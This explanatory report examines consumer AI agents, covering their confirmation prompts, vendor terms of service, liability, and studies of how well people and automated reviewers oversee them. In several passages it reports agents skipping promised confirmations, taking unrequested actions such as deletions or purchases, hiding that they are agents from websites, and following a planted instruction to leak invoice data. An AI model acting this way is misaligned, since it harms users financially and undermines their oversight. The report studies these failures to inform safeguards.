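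Anthropic asks users to watch fewer kinds of tasks than the others do. In its permissions guide, it tells users of Auto to "stay close and review what Claude does" when the work involves money, messages sent in the user's name, or important files, or to consider switching to Manual. Users can leave other tasks, such as a hotel search, unattended.

Staying close helps more when a harmful action takes longer. A user in the same room could stop an agent halfway through deleting a thousand emails. But sending one email takes a single click, and in Auto the automated reviewer may allow it without any signal to the user, so the message is gone before someone nearby looks up. For messages, Anthropic's advice to use Manual is therefore better than its advice to stay close, because in Manual the agent waits for the user to read the address.

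A setting that lets users respond when the agent asks, instead of watching it work, is generally easier for them. Claude and dots offer such settings. Auto browse doesn't, so Google's advice leaves users to either watch the tab or accept the risk.

The products in the "Yes" rows are not necessarily safer. Anthropic advises users to keep risky work out of scheduled tasks, which fits the interface. When workspace agents are set to "Never ask", the interface and the advice both leave people to discover some mistakes only after they have happened. Muse's interface and advice don't conflict either, but users can adjust how proactive it is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. A more proactive agent gives its user more unrequested work to review.

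### The AI Agent Index as an independent check

Vendors wrote most of the documents behind these tables. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from universities including Cambridge, Washington and MIT, gives an outside view of 30 widely used agents. It was published in February 2026 and describes the agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, so it predates Muse, dots and ChatGPT's cloud browser.

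The sample has 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows, chosen from 95 candidates. All are general-purpose products that could work with little supervision and had many users or a major developer behind them. Each product's record has 45 pieces of information, and a second researcher reviewed every entry.

The researchers worked from public documents and correspondence with developers, and explored the interfaces through accounts and demos where they could. They didn't test how the agents behaved. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The Index is therefore good evidence of what vendors disclose, but weaker evidence of whether an agent stops when its vendor says it will.

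Staufer and colleagues' findings on user control broadly match the tables. Four browser agents asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as signing in and paying. Five of the 30 products offered some form of watch mode. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent, while four that work autonomously had no documented stop option. On some business platforms, the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, so an employee might have to halt everyone's work to end one bad run.

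The researchers also graded autonomy on a five-level scale by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They placed browser agents at levels 4 and 5. They rated OpenAI's ChatGPT agent from level 2 to level 4 because the user and the agent could pass control back and forth. The scale measures who makes the decisions, not how much attention the user pays, so an observer might follow every click or look only at the result.

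The Index differs most sharply from the vendor's account on Perplexity's Comet. Perplexity described confirmation prompts, but Staufer and colleagues write that Comet proceeds autonomously once started and that users can't easily intervene until it finishes. The Index involved no testing, so it doesn't show how often Comet asked for confirmation, and a cautious user would assume that it might not.

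Vendors disclosed much less about safety than about features. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each product and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four products had a system card or similar report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model, and 25 products had no published results from internal safety tests. For most products, users can't look up an equivalent of OpenAI's confirmation scores for Operator, though even those scores left a good deal unexplained.

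The Index also covers whether agents disclose what they are to the people and websites they deal with. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of doing this by default. Seven published stable technical identifiers that websites could use to recognize them, while six identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.

Only ChatGPT agent signed its requests cryptographically, so a website could verify where they came from. According to the agent's Index entry, those requests could also carry a generic label resembling Chrome's, so a site that read only the label might have mistaken the agent for a person.

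This gives developers an incentive to build agents that don't identify themselves, since a company like Schwab can more easily block an agent that does, while one that resembles a person may get through. The unidentified agent can then look more capable to its user, who sees only that it completed the task. The user also loses a safeguard, because a company that can't recognize an agent on its website can't ask for a human at the step where it wants one.

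## What the terms of service make the user answer for

The vendor's *terms of service*, the contract a person accepts by using the product, usually make the user bear the loss when a harmful action gets past every check. The clauses below come mainly from US consumer terms. OpenAI has separate terms for Europe and the UK, and consumer law in many places overrides some of the exclusions in vendors' terms.

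### Responsibility for the agent's actions

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "allActions", defined as steps Claude takes on the user's behalf, based on the user's input. These terms took effect on 8 October 2025 and were still current in July 2026. Microsoft's Copilot terms (2025), in force since 24 October 2025, use stronger wording, making a user who asks Copilot to act "solely responsible for those Actions and any results or consequences."

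OpenAI added a clause about agents to its service terms between 11 September and 17 October 2026, around the launch of dots, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, which tracks changes to the contract. The 13 November version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) makes users responsible for what "dots and related agentic features" do and share on their behalf. OpenAI doesn't list the related features, but the cloud browser is presumably one of them. A broader rule in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, already made users responsible for all activity under their accounts.

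Google tells consumers on its auto browse help page that they are responsible even for unexpected purchases. For some business customers, it writes responsibility for agents into the contract. The *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service*, now archived, make the customer solely responsible for configuring agents, giving them access, "supervising the agents" and everything they do. The August 2026 version of the *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience- Essentials Additional Terms of Service* also leaves the customer to decide whether agents are suitable for the job.

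All three companies' consumer clauses tie responsibility to actions taken on the user's behalf, a phrase that could matter after a prompt injection. If a planted instruction makes Claude forward private email to a stranger, the wording supports either side. The user could argue that Claude acted on the attacker's behalf and not on the basis of the user's input. Anthropic could reply that the user's request led Claude to the page with the instruction.

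Anthropic and Microsoft also require an *indemnity*, a promise by the user to cover the company's costs if their use of the product leads someone else to make a claim against the company. For example, if Claude posts a false accusation about a plumber in the user's name and the plumber sues Anthropic, Anthropic could ask the user to pay its legal fees. Under OpenAI's Terms of Use, only businesses and organizations have to give an indemnity, so individual users don't carry this risk.

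### Anthropic's help page and the contract

Anthropic states the user's responsibility for browser actions most plainly in the November 2026 version of its help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Under "Your responsibility", Anthropic writes that users "remain responsible for all browser actions" that Claude carries out for them. Its list covers published content, messages, purchases, and data that Claude reads or changes.

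The safety page is a help page that explains a product, so it isn't obviously a contract. Whether it is binding makes little difference to who is responsible, because the Consumer Terms already cover all of Claude's actions. It matters more for the page's other advice, such as avoiding work accounts with sensitive company data. The Consumer Terms require users to comply with "any guidelines or supplemental terms we may post on the Services", and Anthropic could argue that the safety page is such a guideline. A user could reply that Anthropic "strongly" advises against these uses but doesn't prohibit them.

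The page's list also makes users responsible for respecting other websites' terms, including limits on automated access. Amazon (2025) told Perplexity in a letter dated 31 October that Comet's agents had no authorization to use its store or its customers' accounts. Users who send Claude to a shop are expected to know whether it has a similar rule, although most will find out only when the shop blocks the agent or cancels an order.

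### Watching, answering for the result and being asked

Three commitments in these documents are easy to confuse. A duty to watch governs what the user does during the task. Responsibility for the outcome determines who bears the loss, however carefully the user watched. The vendor's promise to ask first is the only one of the three that lets the user look away.

| Vendor | Duty to watch or review | Responsibility for the outcome | Promise to ask first |
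|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (November 2026) | In the contract: oversight suited to the task, including review of actions and messages | In the contract | In help pages and announcements |
| Anthropic (terms of October 2025) | In the contract: independent confirmation before relying on actions; advice to watch is on help pages | In the contract | On help pages |
| Google, consumer auto browse (August 2026) | On the help page | On the help page | On the help page, as something Gemini "aims" to do |
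| Google, archived Gemini Business terms | In the contract: supervision | In the contract | None in the clause on agents |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot (terms of October 2025) | In the contract: checking information before acting on it | In the contract | None in the Copilot terms |

OpenAI requires users to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", set clear instructions and suitable limits, and review actions and communications. Users must judge for themselves how much oversight is appropriate. They don't have to watch a dot search for hotels, but after a costly mistake OpenAI could say they should have reviewed more.

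The older duties to check an AI system's work suit a chatbot better than an agent. Under OpenAI's Terms of Use, users must evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, "before using or sharing" it. A user can do that with a draft letter, but not with a message that an agent writes and sends without stopping to ask. Anthropic's requirement of independent confirmation raises the same problem, because a user can confirm an action beforehand only if Claude shows it to them.

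No vendor clearly makes its promise to ask before acting binding. Loyal Agents, a project that proposes stronger duties for companies that provide agents, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok in April 2026. It found that none of the four vendors accepted defined duties such as loyalty, care or confirmation, and that paying for a subscription made no material difference. OpenAI's later clause on agents doesn't add a duty to confirm, and Microsoft disclaims any promise that Copilot "will operate as intended."

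OpenAI comes closest to guaranteeing a check with ChatGPT Wallet, which it describes as requiring "a security check for every purchase". That is much firmer than "designed to request confirmation", and the payment token depends on the check, but the statement comes from a product announcement. OpenAI's service terms refer to separate terms for Wallet payments, but the clause still holds users responsible for transactions made on their behalf.

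OpenAI's documentation can also bind the user more readily than it binds OpenAI. The Terms of Use require users to comply with "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies" that OpenAI makes available. Yet OpenAI describes those terms and any service-specific terms as the entire agreement, and doesn't warrant that the services will be free of errors. OpenAI could therefore treat a help page's instruction to stop a suspicious task as the user's obligation without being bound by the page's description of confirmation prompts.

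A public promise can still have legal force outside the contract. US federal law prohibits deceptive commercial claims, and many states let consumers sue over them. A company would risk liability if it advertised that its agent asks the user before every purchase, knowing that the agent often fails to do so. Phrases such as "aims to ask" make such a case harder to prove.

### What the vendor would have to pay

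The companies also limit how much a user can recover from them if they are at fault. The table is for a subscriber who has paid the same monthly fee for a year.

| Vendor | Cap on liability | Free user | $20 a month | $200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (January 2026) | $100 or 12 months' fees for the service, whichever is greater | $100 | $240 | $2,400 |
| Anthropic (October 2025) | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 | $120 | $1,200 |
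| Google (May 2024 terms) | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $200 | $240 | $2,400 |
| Microsoft (September 2026) | One month's fee, or $10 if the service is free | $10 | $20 | $200 |

Google's figures come from the Loyal Agents review and may be out of date, because Google's *Learn more about our updated Terms of Service* (2026) announced new terms. ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Copilot Terms of Service* quotes Microsoft's liability cap, which also limits recovery to direct damages.

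These caps are based on what the user paid for the service, not on how much the user could lose through the accounts the agent can reach. A free user and a $200 subscriber could each lose $900 on a flight the agent booked for the wrong week. Under OpenAI's terms, the cap would cover the whole fare for the subscriber but only $100 of it for the free user.

A cap also only limits what a vendor owes, so the user must first show that it owes anything, and the vendors provide their services "as is", without a warranty that they will work correctly. Anthropic excludes both direct and indirect damages before stating its cap, so the cap seems to apply only where the law doesn't allow the full exclusion. Microsoft adds that Copilot "is for entertainment purposes only", although the product can act in the user's files and on websites. According to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming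 chatbot is for entertainment purposes*, the company plans to change that wording.

Most disputes would not reach an ordinary court. OpenAI requires *arbitration*, in which a private arbitrator decides the case, unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating an account. Individual claims in small claims court are exempt, and that court is probably the more realistic route for a small mistake such as buying the wrong pair of shoes. Microsoft also requires arbitration, and it changed the organization that runs it from the American Arbitration Association to JAMS for cases started after 30 September 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

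Both companies also bar class actions, in which many people sue together. This matters for agents because one faulty update could cause the same small loss for thousands of users, and each would have to decide whether to bring a separate claim over, say, $40. OpenAI does provide for arbitration in batches when 25 or more people with similar claims use the same or similar lawyers, but someone still has to find and organize those people.

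### Shoes bought without a question

Suppose a user lets a dot work in a shoe shop's website, which has the user's credit card on file. The user asks for running shoes in size 43 for no more than $120. The dot orders size 42 for $110 without asking for confirmation. The payment doesn't go through ChatGPT Wallet, so no security check stops it, and the user discovers the order on the card statement.

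#### The vendor

OpenAI's service terms make the user responsible for "transactions made on your behalf." It is hard to argue that the shoe order falls outside that clause, because the user did ask for shoes, even though the dot ignored the size and skipped the question. OpenAI also requires users to monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their financial institution or payment provider. Microsoft sends complaints about a product to the merchant and complaints about the payment to the card issuer, bank or wallet provider.

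The user might instead argue that OpenAI acted as their legal agent. A human agent who ignores a client's instructions can owe the client compensation. OpenAI's agreement with businesses rules out this argument by stating that neither side is the other's agent. Loyal Agents found no such express clause in the consumer terms it reviewed. Consumers could therefore still make the argument, but a court might not accept it, especially when OpenAI says the user is responsible for what dots do.

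#### The shop

Returning the shoes is usually the quickest remedy. US law doesn't generally require a shop to take back goods that have no defects and match the order, so a return there depends on the shop's policy. In the EU and the UK, buyers can generally cancel an online order within 14 days of delivery, with exceptions such as perishable food.

Under OpenAI's earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, an agent's purchase worked much like any other. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* explained to merchants in late 2025 that the shop was the seller and handled refunds and *chargebacks* (card payments that a bank reverses after a dispute). OpenAI soon moved away from the feature, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), but this division of work still makes sense because the shop has the money and can take the goods back.

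If Muse had bought the shoes through Link, the user might also be able to get a refund from Link. Link decides refunds for agent purchases case by case and may refer the buyer to the merchant, whose return policy still applies. Link warns that the agent may have given the merchant a different email address from the one on the user's Link account, so the user may have to check several inboxes for the order number. Link can't supply the number because it has no access to the order details.

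#### The card issuer

A card dispute depends on whether the user describes the charge as unauthorized or as a problem with the purchase. *What is the credit card merchant dispute process?* (2026), from the business banking provider Novo, gives four examples of purchase problems: the item never arrived, it wasn't as described, the customer had already canceled, or the merchant charged twice. The shop sent what the dot ordered, so none of these fits. Novo also tells customers to contact the merchant first.

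Whether the charge was legally unauthorized is a harder question. Under the Truth in Lending Act, the US law on consumer credit, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use of a credit card. Use is unauthorized if another person made the charge without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit from it. *Apparent authority* means the shop could reasonably believe the buyer had permission because of something the cardholder did.

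The user can argue that the dot lacked actual authority because it was supposed to ask before paying. But the card issuer could say that the dot had apparent authority, because the user let it into an account with a saved card and the shop couldn't see that a confirmation was missing. The issuer could also argue that software isn't "another person" under the law, which would leave the user without the protection for unauthorized charges even though no human approved this one.

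Debit cards come under a different federal law, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Its test is whether the person who made the transfer had actual authority, which seems to help the user. However, the law generally does not count a transfer as unauthorized if the user gave that person the card or another means of access, unless the user has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. It is also unsettled whether letting an agent use a shop account with a saved card counts as giving it a means of access.

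The facts of the egg purchase would support a stronger claim. Fowler had asked Operator to find the cheapest eggs, not to buy any, so he could argue that it had no actual authority to buy anything. Apparent authority might still be a problem, because the shop received an ordinary order from a signed-in customer.

#### The law on electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program that starts or responds to transactions without a person reviewing each action. Under section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did, so the lack of a user's confirmation doesn't by itself cancel a sale.

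Section 10 lets a person undo some mistakes in automated transactions. It was written for someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a website that provides no chance to correct the number. The person can avoid the order if all of these conditions hold:

- the individual made the error while dealing with another party's electronic agent;
- that electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error;
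- the individual promptly notified the other party on learning of the error;
- the individual took reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroyed them if told to;
- the individual had not used the goods or benefited from them.

The user can meet the last three by writing to the shop at once and returning the shoes unworn. The first two are much harder to meet. The user asked for size 43, so the error was not the user's but that of the dot, the user's own electronic agent. The shop's checkout is the other party's electronic agent, and it probably showed the size before payment, giving the dot an opportunity to correct the mistake, which it missed.

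A court could treat the dot's mistake as the user's, reasoning that people are responsible for the tools they use. That would help with the first condition but not the second. A court could also decide that the opportunity to correct an error must reach a human. That would favor the user, but it would let buyers undo many purchases that agents made through ordinary checkouts. Section 10 doesn't settle this, though the drafters foresaw in their comments that artificial intelligence might produce autonomous agents, and they left courts room to adapt the definition.

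When these rules don't apply, section 10 refers to other law, including the ordinary law of mistake, which sometimes lets a buyer out of a contract if the seller had reason to know of the error. A shop has reason to question an order for 430 pairs, but not an order for one pair in size 42. OpenAI's promise of a confirmation doesn't change this, because the shop didn't make that promise and can't see whether the user got one.

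The user will therefore probably have to rely on the shop's return policy. If the shop refuses the return, claims against the card issuer and OpenAI are both uncertain, and either could take far more work than $110 justifies. Keeping the original request and the dot's activity record would at least help show that the user asked for size 43 and never approved size 42.

### Risks the user cannot see

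Loyal Agents' finding supports the broader criticism that users who agree to these contracts accept risks they can't assess. The cloud browser has no published rate of skipped confirmations, so users who accept responsibility for its mistakes don't know how many to expect. They also can't check every page for hidden instructions before the agent reads it. Making users responsible gives them a reason to be careful, but it prevents harm only if they can tell which risks to watch for.

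An argument for holding users responsible is that they chose the task and the permissions. OpenAI's clause on agents begins, "You decide how to use dots". The user also knows which Anna should receive an email, whether a hotel must allow dogs, and how much money is in the account. If vendors paid for every wrong order, users would have less reason to write clear requests or read order summaries, and vendors would probably let their agents do less or charge more for them.

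Holding the user responsible is reasonable when the user approves an order for the wrong shoes without reading the agent's accurate summary, or gives the agent a bank login for a task that didn't need one. The case is weaker when the agent skips a question, because the user started the task expecting to be asked. The user can reduce the risk by removing saved cards, but can't make the agent recognize the payment step.

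The vendor is in a better position to carry that particular risk. Suppose an agent skips the question in one of every 100 purchases, one in ten of those purchases is wrong, and each wrong purchase costs $50 to put right. The average cost per purchase is

0.01 × 0.10 × $50 = $0.05.

That cost averages five cents per order for the vendor, but the unlucky user pays the full $50. The vendor can also measure the rate across many users and fix the fault. Its records should show whether the agent asked, which would limit false claims.

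A duty to refund purchases made without the promised approval would be narrow enough to write into a contract. Loyal Agents notes that a company offering an agent can accept limited duties in its own customer agreement, even if the company that supplies the underlying model doesn't. It would be harder to write a similar term for a leaked medical record or an email that ends a friendship, because those losses are difficult to price and money may not repair them.

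## Can users do what these products ask of them?

Making users responsible for an agent's mistakes prevents harm only if they can catch those mistakes. In the earlier model, prompts prevent a fraction *c* × *d* of the harm, where *c* is the share of harmful errors the agent asks about and *d* is the share of those that the user notices.

OpenAI reported that Operator asked for confirmation before 92% of risky actions, whether or not the action was a mistake. Using that figure as *c*, the share of errors that come up for confirmation, assumes that Operator asks about mistaken actions as often as correct ones. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions that need confirmation, asks about 92 of them and gets ten of the 100 wrong. If it asks about mistaken actions at the same rate as the rest, about nine of the ten errors come up for confirmation. But an agent that wrongly thinks the user wants to buy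 something, rather than compare prices, may also be more likely to skip the question. If four of the ten errors are among the eight actions it doesn't ask about, *c* drops to 60%, and a user who notices half of the errors shown prevents 30% of the harm instead of 46%.

Since 2025, researchers have begun to measure *d* by studying how well people supervise agents. Most of these studies are small, and many use simulated tasks.

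### Answering a confirmation prompt

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look right, because the mistake happened several steps earlier.

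Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action, such as the file and recipient | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
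| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, plus a sentence linking the earlier steps to the action | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

If an agent asked users about 92% of its harmful errors, the short description would prevent about 41% of the harm and the most informative prompt about 70%. Most of the gain came from showing people more information. With only 20 volunteers per prompt, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

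Volunteers found the better prompts more demanding than the short one and took about twice as long to answer them. Some workplace products, such as Copilot Studio with its approval emails, are closer to the top of the table.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 Americans who don't work in software, which makes them more like the users of consumer agents. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including inbox work and a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

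Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of those seven, so *d* is about 60%. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. For example, 88% of this group let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group approved 32% of the unrequested actions. But about a third let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which they are less likely to have wanted.

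In both studies, harmful or unrequested actions were far more common than they are likely to be in daily use, and sessions lasted 20 minutes or less. Both facts probably made participants more alert than someone who has used an agent for months. But participants weren't risking their own money or files, and people who are may read more carefully.

### Checking plans, live work and results

To approve a plan, users have to spot any mistakes before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes an experiment in which 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an older model, for tasks such as booking flights and arranging a television repair. Three of the six plans were flawed. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed one, depending on the task and group.

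One flaw was a step that contained two currency exchanges, although the assistant could carry out only one action per step. People might more easily notice a less technical mistake, such as a plan that names the wrong city.

Letting participants edit the plans didn't reliably help. With editing, the success rate for the currency task rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But some participants damaged plans that were already correct. In an alarm-setting task, the success rate was 89% to 95% without editing and 75% to 82% with it.

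Approving each step raised the success rate in one task, a trip to Japan, from at most 6% to more than 20%. In that task, the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Approving a plan at the start, as in Chrome's auto browse, wouldn't have revealed that mistake.

Watching an agent work can make people more cautious. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 22 people on websites with 16 kinds of *dark patterns*, which are manipulative designs such as pre-ticked boxes. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, or skip the rest if they disagreed with what Operator was doing.

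People who supervised Operator avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on ten of the designs, equally often on four and less often on two. When boxes were already ticked, for example, 80% of those supervising Operator avoided the manipulation, compared with 33% of those working alone.

Much of this improvement came from ending the task whenever Operator did something unexpected. That is safe in an experiment, but in daily use it would also end many harmless tasks.

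Supervisors also tended to look only at what Operator had selected. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted a pack of trash bags and later realized that they might be too small. Eight participants described switching between Operator's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions as they switched. Watching therefore helped supervisors notice strange behavior by the agent, but made it harder for them to spot a better product elsewhere on the page.

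Users who don't watch have to find mistakes in the finished work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype meant to help researchers study how people oversee agents (*Magentic-UI*, 2025). Users can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions.

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, ten ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, Magentic-UI couldn't find the child's ticket price, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

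In a later study, 12 other employees judged finished answers. They saw either the usual record of the agent's work or a redesigned version that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each version.

The redesign helped people find errors faster, but it also raised their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks may have contributed. A tidy order summary could similarly make a shopper more confident when approving the wrong size.

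These participants had some experience with agents, and they had about five minutes for each answer with nothing else to do. A user who comes back from a meeting to three finished tasks would probably check them less carefully.

### Approval fatigue and rare failures

Most data on everyday use come from coding agents, whose users often see dozens of permission prompts in a session. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying attention to prompts after answering many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the prompts in its coding agent.

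A 93% acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which are harmful, and the user refuses 70. The acceptance rate is 93% whether the user refused all ten harmful requests or none of them.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners say they become less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when pressed for time. A vendor that treats repeated approval as a sign of growing trust may therefore be mistaking haste for trust.

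Some users turn off the prompts altogether. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review were a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and people's files. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. A consumer prompt can have the same weakness if it asks permission to submit a form without saying that the form includes the user's phone number.

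Even a user who gets few prompts may struggle to stay alert when the agent is almost always right. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In some tasks the code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of these 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

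A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's code had visibly failed in the previous task. When a task with correct code came between the failure and the hidden defect, they fixed one of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the true drop may be much smaller. Still, users whose agent has handled their shopping correctly for weeks have far more reason to relax than participants had after one correct task.

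Careful checking may not be worth the user's time. Suppose one in every 200 orders is wrong and the user spends 33 seconds on each prompt, as people did with the most informative version in Hossain and colleagues' study. The user would spend 110 minutes reading prompts for every wrong order. If they caught 76% of the wrong orders, each one they stopped would take about 145 minutes of reading. Skipping most of that work is sensible for shoes they can return for free, but not for a $20,000 transfer.

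### Do experienced users oversee agents better?

Users who stop approving every action may have learned when to step in. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to Blockchain News. By 750 sessions, that figure was above 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

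CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reproduces Anthropic's interpretation that experienced users stop reviewing each action and intervene only when necessary. This is a plausible way to supervise, since a programmer who lets the agent run and stops it when it opens the wrong file may achieve more than one who clicks "yes" to every action.

The figures don't show that these users catch more mistakes, though. A user who no longer gets prompts can object only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if the user paid no more attention. People also interrupt to add a detail or because they change their minds. The Decoder interpreted the same study as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

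The rise in automatic approval is also hard to interpret. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default. Some users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start and changed the setting once they knew the product.

Dissanayake and colleagues' study is a more direct test because the researchers knew where the defects were. Participants who knew Python, the language used in the tasks, were better at fixing the defects, but those with more experience of AI agents were not. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

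If the same is true of consumer agents, familiarity with the subject helps users catch mistakes more than experience with the agent does. A frequent flyer would notice that a 35-minute connection is too short for a large airport, even the first time an agent books for them. Someone who rarely flies might miss it even after the agent has successfully ordered their groceries a hundred times.

Interrupting an agent also suits programming better than many consumer tasks. A programmer is often at the screen while the agent works and can usually restore an earlier version of a file. A person whose agent works in a cloud browser may be away from the screen when it sends the wrong email, and can't take the email back.

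### Fewer prompts: rules and automated reviewers

Vendors have tried to reduce prompts by letting users set rules in advance. Yan tested this with another group, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve or reject every action. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

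It is unclear why the rules made people more lenient, though people may have felt that the rules already protected them. The result suggests a risk for products such as dots, which rely on users to write their own limits. A rule also only helps if the user is willing to choose "never". Someone who never wants an agent to delete anything can set that rule in advance, but someone who sometimes wants it to clear out an inbox will probably choose "ask".

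Automated reviewers, such as the one in Claude's Auto mode and the separate check on dots, take over many of these decisions. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with such a reviewer. But when OpenAI's coding agent needs to operate an app on the user's computer, the request for access still goes to the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

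Yan's study also included an automated reviewer, which had to either allow each action or refer it to the user. It referred all seven unrequested actions and three of the 11 required ones, so participants answered ten prompts instead of 18. They blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the 60% blocked by participants who were asked about every action.

The gap is too small to show that the reviewer made things worse. But the result doesn't support the hope Meta's executives expressed about Muse that people will be more careful when asked fewer questions. A session of about 11 minutes may have been too short for fatigue to set in, and fewer questions could still help over months of use.

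The reviewer had found every unrequested action, and the misses came from the people it consulted. If a reviewer flags a share *a* of harmful actions and sends them to a user who stops a share *d*, the two together prevent

*a* × *d*

of the harm. If the reviewer blocks those actions itself, it prevents *a*. In Yan's simulated day, blocking would have stopped all seven unrequested actions instead of 54% of them. It would also have stopped three actions that the user needed, and a user who can't get an airport ride booked will soon look for a way to turn the reviewer off.

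Hossain and colleagues found a similar advantage for blocking. They tested a program that tracks where each file's contents came from, so it could recognize that report.csv contained raw invoice rows. When the program could block actions, one agent's share of harmful outcomes fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer harmless tasks. The program needs a reliable record of what the agent has read and written, which may be harder to keep for a browser agent that moves among ordinary websites.

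The evidence from real use again comes from coding. Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which its coding agent went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic says the reviewer doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. It has also found that the reviewer catches more dangerous commands than people do, which is consistent with that advice if few people review carefully.

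In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The user could have settled that question at once. A reviewer can be very good at spotting an unexpected transfer or a password being sent to a stranger without knowing what the user intended.

Only the user can answer some questions. In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the calculation based on the average price, one on the highest price and one on weekend prices only. A reviewer couldn't have chosen among these by reading the request more carefully. It also couldn't tell which of two Annas should get a quote if the user had written only "Anna".

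A product could therefore let the reviewer block actions that nobody requested, and ask the user only about choices that depend on their preferences. Tang and colleagues' participants were similarly happy for an agent to fill in forms and search for information, but they wanted to choose the product and make the important financial decisions themselves. One asked for the top three options instead of a single choice to confirm. A user who saw three packs of trash bags side by side would at least have a chance to notice that one is too small.
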